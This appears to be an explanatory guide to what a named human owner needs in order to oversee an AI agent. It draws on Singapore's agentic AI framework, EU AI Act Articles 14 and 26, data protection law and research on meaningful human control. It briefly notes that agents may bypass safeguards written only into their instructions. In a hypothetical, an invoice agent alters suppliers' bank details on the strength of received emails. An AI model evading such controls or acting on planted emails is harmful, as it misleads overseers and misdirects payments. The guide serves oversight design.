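# What a named human owner must understand to oversee an AI agent meaningfully

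## AI agents, their owners and the work of oversight

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps, with tools such as email, databases or payments. While a chatbot can answer a question about an overdue invoice, an agent can also find the invoice, check it against the order and pay it. Because an agent acts, its mistakes can have direct effects, such as money sent to the wrong account or an email that nobody can recall. Some organisations have responded by giving each agent a named owner, the individual on record as answerable for its purpose, permissions and behaviour.

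The practice of naming owners for AI systems is spreading through government and corporate software. Singapore's Government Technology Agency is building a registry for 150,000 public officers that will track their agents' owners and activities, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). In Australia, the second version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. The agency's *Standard for accountability* requires departments to keep a register of the AI uses covered by the policy, with the name and email address of an "accountable use case owner" for each. Microsoft, whose Entra Agent ID service gives agents identities in a company's directory, advises customers to designate a party accountable for each agent's actions, access and security.

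Entering a person's name in a register as the owner of an AI agent does not ensure that they can do anything about the agent. Oversight is meaningful when the person overseeing the agent can understand what it is doing, has the power to change it and can do so in time. An overseer is any person who watches, approves, corrects or stops an AI system. The named owner may do this personally or leave it to others.

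Suppose a finance manager is the named owner of an agent that handles 2,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and proposes a payment. Ten proposals a month (0.5%) are faulty, for example because the amount is wrong or the bank account isn't the supplier's. The manager has 20 hours a month for oversight. These figures are invented, but the setting is realistic. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, runs its monthly payroll through an agent that computes salaries, validates expense claims and cross-checks account details before it pays anyone. The case appears in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents.

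### The parts of an agent

IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but its framework breaks a typical one into parts, all of which the invoice agent would have. The central part is a model, usually a large language model, which reads text and works out the next steps. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's job and what it should avoid. Memory holds information from earlier work or outside sources, such as the bank details a supplier used last time. Tools connect the model to other systems, so that it can search the purchase orders or enter a payment proposal as well as write about invoices.

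The remaining parts, controls and logging, are there for safety. Controls limit what the agent can do. According to IMDA, they include access controls, which set what the agent may see, use or change; guardrails, which monitor and constrain its behaviour before, during or after an action; and requirements for human approval. Logging stores the agent's steps, tool calls and results in an activity record, which someone can later use to work out what happened.

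An owner needs to distinguish instructions from controls. Suppose the company wants a second check on every payment above €10,000. Somebody can write that into the agent's instructions, and the model will probably comply most of the time, or set the limit in the payment system, where it holds whatever the model produces. Only the limit in the payment system is a permission, meaning a software-enforced rule on what the agent may read, change, send or spend. IMDA prefers system-level controls for higher-risk actions because an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard that exists only in its instructions.

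The same faulty payment can also have different causes. The model may misread a total, the instructions may leave out credit notes, or the memory may hold the number of an account that the supplier closed in March. The manager could not tell from the payment alone which of these caused the error.

### Range of actions and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes an agent's range of actions from its autonomy. The range of actions, which IMDA calls the "action-space", is the set of things the agent can do. The agent's tools and its permissions on those tools determine this range. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on how much its instructions leave open and how far people take part in the work.

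An agent that can write to a database can do more than one that can only read it, and an agent that can reach a bank's systems can do more than one confined to the company's own. A computer-use agent has the widest range of actions. It operates a computer and browser much as a person would, by clicking and typing, so no short list of tools sets the limits of what it can do.

The two properties vary independently. IMDA shows this with four versions of a software engineering agent, and a similar grid for the invoice agent might look like this:

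| | Narrow range of actions | Wide range of actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | Sees a list of invoices but needs approval to open any of them; cannot write to any system | Corrects supplier records and releases payments, but follows a fixed procedure and waits for approval at each step |
| **High autonomy** | Searches all invoices and orders in whatever way it chooses to find mismatches; cannot change anything or contact anyone | Chooses how to settle each invoice, writes to suppliers, changes their bank details and releases payments |

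In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad a failure would be, while its autonomy affects how likely a failure is, because an agent that chooses its own steps is harder to predict. A manager who worries about the ten faulty proposals can adjust the two separately. Taking away the tool that edits bank details rules out one kind of damage. A stricter procedure may make errors rarer, but any that get through can do as much harm as before.

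### The owner and everyone else

The word "owner" is ambiguous. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, an owner is a technical administrator, typically a developer or IT specialist, who manages an agent's settings and credentials. An agent doesn't need an owner, but it must have a sponsor, whom Microsoft describes as a business representative accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions about whether to keep it. A sponsor can disable the agent but cannot change its settings. Colleagues would call the finance manager the agent's owner, but Microsoft's system would list the manager as a sponsor. A sponsor can also be a group. If someone creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, that person automatically becomes the sponsor, so people can become accountable for an agent without having agreed to it.

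The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the EU AI Act. *Article 3* defines a provider as the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is the person or body that uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Both are usually organisations. If the manager's company bought the invoice agent from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the company is the deployer. If the company built the agent and ran it under its own name, it would be both.

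The manager is an employee to whom the deployer has given a task, and is neither the provider nor the deployer under the EU AI Act. The Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems, which include those in categories such as hiring or credit scoring. For these systems, Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

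The remaining two roles are the builder, who designs and configures the agent, and the user, who works with it day to day. The builder may work at the software firm or in the company's own IT department. A user might be the accounts clerk who forwards invoices to the agent and deals with suppliers' complaints.

PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, divides these roles among different people. Its staff use an application with three coordinated agents to draft research and analysis for internal reports. In IMDA's case study, a use case owner confirms that the application serves a legitimate business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for ensuring appropriate human oversight. An in-house team called the AI Factory selects the model, designs the prompts, configures the tools and watches for changes in the model. A technology risk team advises on controls and access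 rights. End users and subject specialists check each draft for accuracy.

So the accountable person at PwC need not build the agents or review their drafts. That is a reasonable division of labour, and the Australian standard expressly allows something like it. Agencies may split accountability between business and technology areas, and an owner may delegate the actions that come with the role. But the owner then depends on other people for information. If the AI Factory replaces the model, the owner's understanding of how the agents behave will be out of date until someone mentions the change. The owner may also be the last to learn that the specialists have started approving drafts without checking them properly.

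### Approving, watching and reviewing

Oversight takes three main forms, which differ in when the person can act. In the first, a person approves each action. The agent issues an approval request and waits until someone allows or refuses that action. In the second, a person watches and can interrupt. The agent carries on unless that person steps in, so they have to notice a problem while the work is under way. In the third, a person reviews the activity record or the results after the agent has finished, and corrects whatever can still be fixed. For the finance manager, these forms would respectively mean clicking "allow" on each proposal, watching a live queue with a stop button to hand, and checking a selection of payments at the end of the month.

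People often use "human in the loop" for different roles without distinguishing them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, lists seven positions that the phrase can cover, from setting a goal to investigating an incident, each with different information and a different workload. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), as summarised in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop. A person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, which produces no output without them. A person on the loop stands outside the process, which would run anyway, and can prevent, modify or override its output. On this account, only the person on the loop exercises oversight in the full sense. Someone who must approve every output is in the loop,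 and provides no oversight if they approve as a matter of routine.

The conclusion is a little strong. IMDA recommends a person's approval before irreversible actions as a way of making oversight meaningful, and a manager who refused the ten faulty proposals and approved the other 1,990 would surely have overseen the agent. But Baum and Laux are right that an approval button is not by itself evidence of oversight. Oversight depends on whether the person forms an independent judgement before pressing it. The usual threat to that judgement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or action without enough independent checking. IMDA considers this a particular danger when a system has been reliable in the past, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of it.

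Reviewing an agent's work afterwards lets one person cover far more of it, but delays any correction. Faas and colleagues studied eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read anonymised logs of 159 students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. Their feedback went into the model only once in that time, and they remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference.

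Reviewing an AI agent's payments after they are made can be too late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that after-the-fact review is not enough for irreversible actions, including financial transactions, if it leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overpaying a supplier will seldom pose such a risk, but the review still has the same limitation. Once the money has reached a fraudster's account, a review can establish the loss and perhaps start a recovery, but it cannot prevent the payment. Asking for approval at that point does not help either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes a request made after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

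In practice people mix these approaches. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) set constraints in advance, followed the agent's work as it happened or checked the result, depending on risk, trust and time pressure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar mix among developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by the AI developer Anthropic which suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

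The finance manager must also choose a mix of oversight methods. Spending all 20 hours on the 2,000 proposals would allow 36 seconds for each and leave no time to learn how the agent works or find out why a payment went wrong. A manager who approved every proposal unread would still be right 199 times in 200, so a month of unread approvals could look fine. Live watching covers only the hours the manager spends on it. A review at the end of the month allows time to read some invoices properly, but the money may be gone by then. Whichever mix the manager chooses, the register lists the manager as the owner, and the auditors will look up that name when a supplier reports that a payment never came. What would have to be true for this manager to answer for the agent?

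## What the law requires of the person assigned to oversee

The legal requirements depend on what the agent is used for. The EU AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do, but only for high-risk systems, and an agent that pays invoices is not one. Suppose, then, that the finance manager's company also uses an agent to rank job applicants. The agent reads the CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and sends a rejection email to everyone in the bottom half. A recruiter is its named owner.

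### Which agents the rules cover

The Act classifies AI systems largely by their intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide to the rules, includes recruitment among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Paying suppliers is not on the list. The invoice agent could lose a great deal of money in an afternoon, but Article 14 directs oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not include a company's own financial losses.

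A new use can change an agent's classification. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a guide from the legal blog Data Protection Report, lists performance management and sifting CVs as high-risk purposes for an agent. If the company adapted the invoice agent to score its accounts clerks on speed and accuracy, the agent could become a high-risk system. The company could also count as its provider, because the guide treats creating an agent for a high-risk purpose as a provider's activity, even when the organisation plans to keep the agent for its own use.

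The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state explicitly that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category. *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that such involvement cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. The company therefore can't avoid the rules by having the recruiter approve each ranking. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants from their CVs is profiling.

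The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, the reasons were delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when supporting measures such as standards were ready, but the final text fixes them.

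An applicant-ranking agent already in service on 2 December 2027 may stay outside the rules for longer, because under Article 111(2) they apply to such systems only after a significant change in design. According to the text on EUR-Lex, this grace period also covers further units of the same type and model, provided that the design stays the same. It is hard to say how the rule will work for agents. Replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change, but the recital on the grace period gives no examples.

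For the two agents, the position is roughly as follows.

| | Invoice agent | Agent that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Applies now | Applies now |
| Instructions for use and design for oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Does not apply | From 2 December 2027 |
| Assigned overseers, monitoring, suspension and reporting (Article 26) | Does not apply | From 2 December 2027 |
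| Data protection rules on automated decisions | Seldom relevant | Apply now |

### What the provider must build

Article 14 mostly concerns the provider. Its first paragraph requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, and specifically mentions the interface. The Omnibus did not change the article, and the European Commission's consolidated text, current to 27 July 2026, marks no amendment in it.

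The second paragraph requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks from both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the third, the oversight measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds some measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For the applicant-ranking agent, the provider might build in a 24-hour hold on rejection emails and specify that a recruiter should read a sample of the low-ranked CVs each week.

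Under *Recital 73*, part of the Act's introductory text (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. A 24-hour hold in the email system would be such a constraint, but an instruction telling the agent to wait 24 hours would not. Recitals guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves, so this is weaker than a rule in Article 14.

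The fourth paragraph comes closest in the Act to describing the overseer's job. The provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a practical guideline on them, AESIA (2025), which uses two invented systems as examples, one that grants welfare aid and one that sets insulin doses. The guideline isn't binding, and it predates the Omnibus.

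Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, which includes detecting anomalies and unexpected performance. Because only relevant capacities and limitations count, the recruiter needn't know how a language model computes its next word, but should know if the agent tends to misread foreign qualifications. Much of this information should come from the instructions for use that Article 13 requires the provider to supply. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

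AESIA wants this information in terms the overseer understands. In its welfare example, the officials who grant aid learn how accurate the predictions have been and how consistently the system treats similar families, while the technicians get the same information in technical terms. An equivalent for the recruiter would be a report on whether the system ranks applicants with similar experience near each other.

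**Point (b) concerns staying aware of automation bias.** This requirement is modest, since a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. AESIA goes further by recommending a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether people notice. In the welfare example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to spot the error, mark it and supply the right range. AESIA would confine this mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live work could cause a real one. That precaution is sensible, but it means the exercise measures how people behave in a test rather than in live work.

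Point (c) concerns interpreting the output. Suppose the agent gives a job applicant 82 out of 100. The number might estimate how well the applicant would do the job, or measure how closely the CV resembles those of people the company hired before. A recruiter would use it differently in each case. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the result. The recruiter can then disagree with a specific claim, such as "With two more years of experience, this applicant would have ranked 12th."

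Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can disregard the ranking by interviewing the applicant in 40th place. Reversing an output is harder once an agent has acted on it. A second email can withdraw a rejection, but by then the applicant may have taken another job. AESIA recommends that the system record both what it proposed or did and what the person finally did, which would at least show how often the recruiter departs from the ranking.

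Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". It is not obvious what a safe state would be for an agent partway through 300 rejection emails. AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation, however much autonomy the system has, and a continuity plan so that the work can go on without it.

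The fifth paragraph of Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. No other paragraph of the article requires a person to check an output before anyone acts on it.

AESIA would still have a person validate each action in most high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act and giving a person the ability to reverse its actions later, which it calls "human on the loop" (a narrower use of the phrase than Baum and Laux's). AESIA also concedes in the guideline that there are often too many actions for a person to intervene in every one. It doesn't say what a recruiter should do with 600 applicants and ten hours,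 which allows one minute to validate each placement.

### What the deployer must staff and do

Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, the provider of the applicant-ranking agent must build the override, but the company that uses the agent must assign a recruiter who knows when to use the override and has permission to do so. The override is of little use if the recruiter needs the head of department's consent to interview anyone outside the top ten.

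The article doesn't define any of its four terms or mention time. "Support" can reasonably include time, since nobody can oversee an agent without it, but the article doesn't set a number of hours. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the measures the provider has specified.

Other duties in the same article fall on the company but depend on the overseer's work. The deployer must monitor the system according to the instructions for use. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. According to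 the summary the European Commission publishes with the article, the deployer must also keep the logs for at least six months, tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

Suppose the recruiter notices that no applicant over 50 has reached the top half in three months. That is surely a reason to consider that the agent may present a risk, and the company would have to suspend it. It could also be a serious incident. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definition of that term, which includes any malfunction that leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, and EU law forbids age discrimination in hiring. But the company can act only if the recruiter looks at the pattern across months and then tells somebody who can suspend the agent. Article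 26 contains no procedure for telling that person.

Six months of logs may not be enough in such a case, because an applicant might learn only after eight months that age played a part in the rejection. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European standards body, would extend the period for irreversible harms until people can identify them. The applicant may also have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the decision, and whoever writes that explanation will need the logs.

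The Act partly requires a named individual. The deployer must assign oversight to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so neither a department nor a second AI agent can fill the role. The company must therefore be able to say who these people are. But Article 26 does not require a single owner or a public register, and the person named on the company's register need not be one of those assigned. The Australian standard goes further, with its register of named owners.

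The Act does not make that individual liable as an overseer. Its duties fall on the "operators" listed in Article 3: providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. An employee who watches a system for an employer is none of these. The company would pay any fine, which for breaches of most operator duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. A self-employed person who uses a high-risk agent in business could be liable, because a deployer can be a natural person. The Act also doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the recruiter, or displace any national law on employees' negligence.

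AESIA's guideline could mislead readers about who is liable under the Act. One passage assigns final responsibility for a system's actions to people at the provider and the organisation using it. Another, on automation bias, describes final responsibility as "inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system". The second statement is fine as advice on attitude, because a recruiter who feels responsible may read more carefully, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 makes those people liable.

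### AI literacy before and after the Omnibus

None of this applies to the finance manager, because the invoice agent isn't high-risk. Article 4, on AI literacy, still applies because it covers every AI system, whatever its risk. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

*Article 4* originally obliged providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. The Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement from national governments. law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026) reported in March that Parliament's committees insisted on keeping a duty. The final text, a compromise, requires organisations to "take measures to support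 the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. A&O Shearman describe this as an obligation of means, a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result.

Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The change may matter little in practice, because the old duty was already loose. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written for the original version, told employers that they did not have to measure what their employees knew, although without measuring it they could hardly show that it was sufficient.

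In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells organisations to meet the new duty by providing a general understanding of AI, considering their own role and the risks of the specific system in its context, and keeping up with changes. They do not need standardised training, external certificates or an AI officer. The regulator suggests three stages of training, covering first the basics, then the particular technology the organisation uses, and then each role. It recommends keeping a record of the measures, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results.

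An online course on language models, with a short session on the invoice agent, would probably satisfy Article 4 for the finance manager. The Act doesn't require anyone to check whether this training would help the manager catch a wrong bank account.

The recruiter is better protected from December 2027, because Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training. The employer's efforts to train them are not enough. The Omnibus softened the general duty of literacy but did not remove this requirement. AESIA recommends that training for high-risk systems end with an evaluation, and that the organisation pay special attention to training when a new version arrives. A company that sends its recruiter on the same general course as everyone else may comply with Article 4 but not with Article 26.

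### Does the oversight have to work?

Suppose the provider of the applicant-ranking agent tests it with 20 experienced recruiters. They have clear explanations, a good override and a stop button, but on average they catch six of the 50 obvious errors in the rankings. Whether the provider has a legal problem depends on whether people can "effectively oversee" this agent, and legal scholars and researchers disagree about how to read that phrase.

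On one reading, Article 14 requires oversight that is actually effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) takes this view and raises concerns about enforcement. An inspector can check documentation, cybersecurity or accuracy against a standard or threshold, but effective human oversight is harder to check this way because it depends on what a particular person does with a particular system. On this reading, a catch rate of 6 in 50 (the share of faulty outputs that overseers stop) looks like a failure.

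The narrower reading is that Article 14 requires only that effective oversight be possible. The wording gives this some support, since systems must be such that people "can" oversee them, and overseers must be "enabled" to do the five things in paragraph 4. A recruiter who can override the ranking but never does is still enabled to do so. The paragraph on biometric identification also supports the narrower reading, because there the legislators explicitly required people to check the output before anyone acted on it, but they did not do so for recruitment.

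A practical argument also supports the narrower reading. The provider sells the agent to hundreds of companies and cannot make their recruiters pay attention, so it would be strange to hold the provider in breach because a customer assigned oversight to someone with no time for it.

That argument shows only that the provider can't be responsible for every overseer's performance, not that the word "effectively" is redundant. If 20 competent recruiters, with adequate time and training, miss 44 of 50 obvious errors, the problem is plausibly the design, and it is hard to see how people can effectively oversee the agent. An intermediate reading therefore seems better, in which the provider must build something that suitable people, working in the conditions the instructions specify, could oversee with some success. The deployer must then supply those people and conditions.

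Even on that reading, Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider and a deployer could each comply with their article and still let most errors through. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* is right that this makes inspectors' job difficult. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) objected that the draft law put little emphasis on the responsibilities of human overseers. Article 26(2) of the final Act partly addresses this by specifying more about who overseers should be, but the Act still specifies little about how well they should do the job.

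Technical standards may fill part of the gap. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a February article from the German association of electrical engineers, said a single standard, EN 18229-1, was expected to cover oversight, logging and transparency. The drafters have since split it up. The draft prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging, and oversight has moved to prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute published for comment in August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

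The new draft has clauses on several matters that the Act leaves vague, including the time a person has to react, situations in which real-time intervention is technically impossible, overload, and the review of oversight assignments. It also has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate heading for approval of every action, which AESIA usually recommends for high-risk systems.

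Once the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The provider in the example could then use the standard to show compliance, and a serious test for automation bias might reveal the 44 missed errors before the agent went on sale. But the document is a draft, and DIN says it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It will affect a recruiter mostly through the product and its instructions.

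The Commission has also been preparing guidance. European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the documents the Commission planned for 2026, including guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. Those guidelines are the natural place to explain what "effectively" means. The draft guidelines of May 2026 deal with the earlier question of which systems are high-risk.

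### Data protection law and Singapore's framework

Data protection law deals more directly with what the person does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the AI Act leaves in place, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as rejecting a job applicant. The restriction may not apply if a person is involved in the decision, so employers have an incentive to add one. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which state that the involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

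A recruiter who approves every ranking unread would fail that test, even if the software made overriding easy. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU made the law harder to evade with its *SCHUFA* ruling, about a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, a recruiter who almost always follows the agent's ranking may not be the one making the decision.

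Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. In its guidance on AI and data protection, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against it.

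The recruiter's involvement does not affect whether the agent is high-risk under the AI Act or whether the Act's duties apply, but real involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A company that documents its recruiter as a meaningful decision-maker should expect the data protection authority to ask how many rankings the recruiter has actually changed.

Little of this helps the finance manager, because paying a company's invoice is seldom a significant decision about an individual. Singapore's framework for agents, which IMDA has updated to version 1.5, does cover such payments, since its scope doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses. Its recommendations fall into four groups: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly. The recommendations on accountability include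 deciding where an agent must stop for approval and how to audit whether the oversight works.

The framework is voluntary, so IMDA cannot fine a company for ignoring it. A European company could still follow it, or could give the finance manager the five abilities in Article 14(4). A manager who can't interpret the agent's proposals or stop its payments would struggle to answer for them, whether or not the Act classes the agent as high-risk.

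## Checking that the owner has enough authority and time

The company may list the finance manager as the invoice agent's owner before anyone asks whether the manager can do the job. Article 26(2) would require the company to give its overseers authority and support if the agent were high-risk. Because it isn't, the manager has to ask for both, preferably before accepting the role.

The owner also has a moral reason to ask early. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot should check that the system will allow the right action in an emergency, or have someone else check. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for a later collision, even if the system left no choice by then. That responsibility comes from the missed check,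 much as a drunk driver's comes from the decision to drink. But pilots also depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed to do their part, the responsibility may be theirs.

The same reasoning applies to the manager. If nobody can stop the agent, a manager who took it on without asking who could has a weaker excuse.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that effective oversight requires the overseer to have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

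Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The manager has it if refusing a payment stops the payment. A refuse button that the payment system ignores is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and so is a complaint that nobody considers by default. An unattractive option is still real. For example, the manager could halt every payment on the last day of the quarter, even though this would annoy many suppliers.

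Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it, even if that knowledge is imperfect. The manager needs to be able to find out that a supplier's bank account has changed, and to know which action would hold the payment and what else it would disrupt.

A person's self-control, meaning their ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it, depends heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reading 400 correct invoices in a week could have the same effect.

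A person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests. To check for this, the manager should look for conflicts between roles. If the manager's bonus depends on paying suppliers within 30 days, every held invoice puts that bonus at risk. Paperwork can also discourage intervention. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand because they can't think of a good explanation for rejecting it.

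According to the same paper, the first three of these conditions together make a person morally responsible. So a manager who lacks any of them is not morally responsible for preventing the faulty payment, whatever the register shows. Legal responsibility can differ, as the paper acknowledges. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The manager can therefore use their conditions to decide what to ask about, but not to determine whether oversight is effective enough.

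Suppose the manager can see everything the agent does and refuse individual payments, but cannot change its permissions. In February the manager notices that the agent has changed three suppliers' bank details because of emails it received. The manager refuses the three payments, but the agent still has the tool that edits bank details and can do the same thing tomorrow. The manager knows about the problem, is paying attention and wants to fix it, but has no causal power over the source of the risk, and a better dashboard would not change that.

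The answer changes if the IT department must remove the tool whenever the manager asks. The manager then has causal power through other people, as managers often do. If IT can put the request at the bottom of its queue, the manager has something closer to a pseudo-option.

Lack of power may also affect how overseers see themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured participants' feelings, not their knowledge, but a company that wants its owner to feel answerable should probably take those feelings seriously.

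### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the debate about autonomous weapons to propose two necessary conditions for a whole system, including its people, to be under meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. An image classifier failed this condition even though it had told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good results are therefore not enough, because the system must also respond correctly if the facts are different.

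The company pays an invoice because it owes the supplier money. Suppose the invoice agent has in effect been approving invoices whose layout and order number look familiar. It could be right all year, until a fraudster copies the layout. The manager can test whether the agent tracks the company's reason for paying by asking if it would still have proposed this payment had the goods never arrived.

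The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same gap could easily arise in an accounts department if the developer knows that the agent trusts emails from lookalike addresses but assumes finance will check them, while the manager expects to be held responsible but assumes the agent verifies senders.

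What happens to these conditions if the manager can see the agent but not change its permissions? Tracking may fail, because the manager's good reason for stopping changes to bank details doesn't affect what the agent does. But it need not fail, since the relevant reasons can belong to somebody else, such as a head of IT who controls the permissions sensibly. Tracing could even succeed, because its definition requires understanding and a sense of responsibility, and the manager has both. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do add that the point of tracing is to have people who are able and motivated to prevent harm.)

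So the company might have the agent under meaningful human control even though the agent's named owner controls very little. That may be acceptable for the company. Causal power is the more useful test for someone deciding whether to become the named owner, because it concerns what that person can do.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen to people who accept responsibility without enough control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

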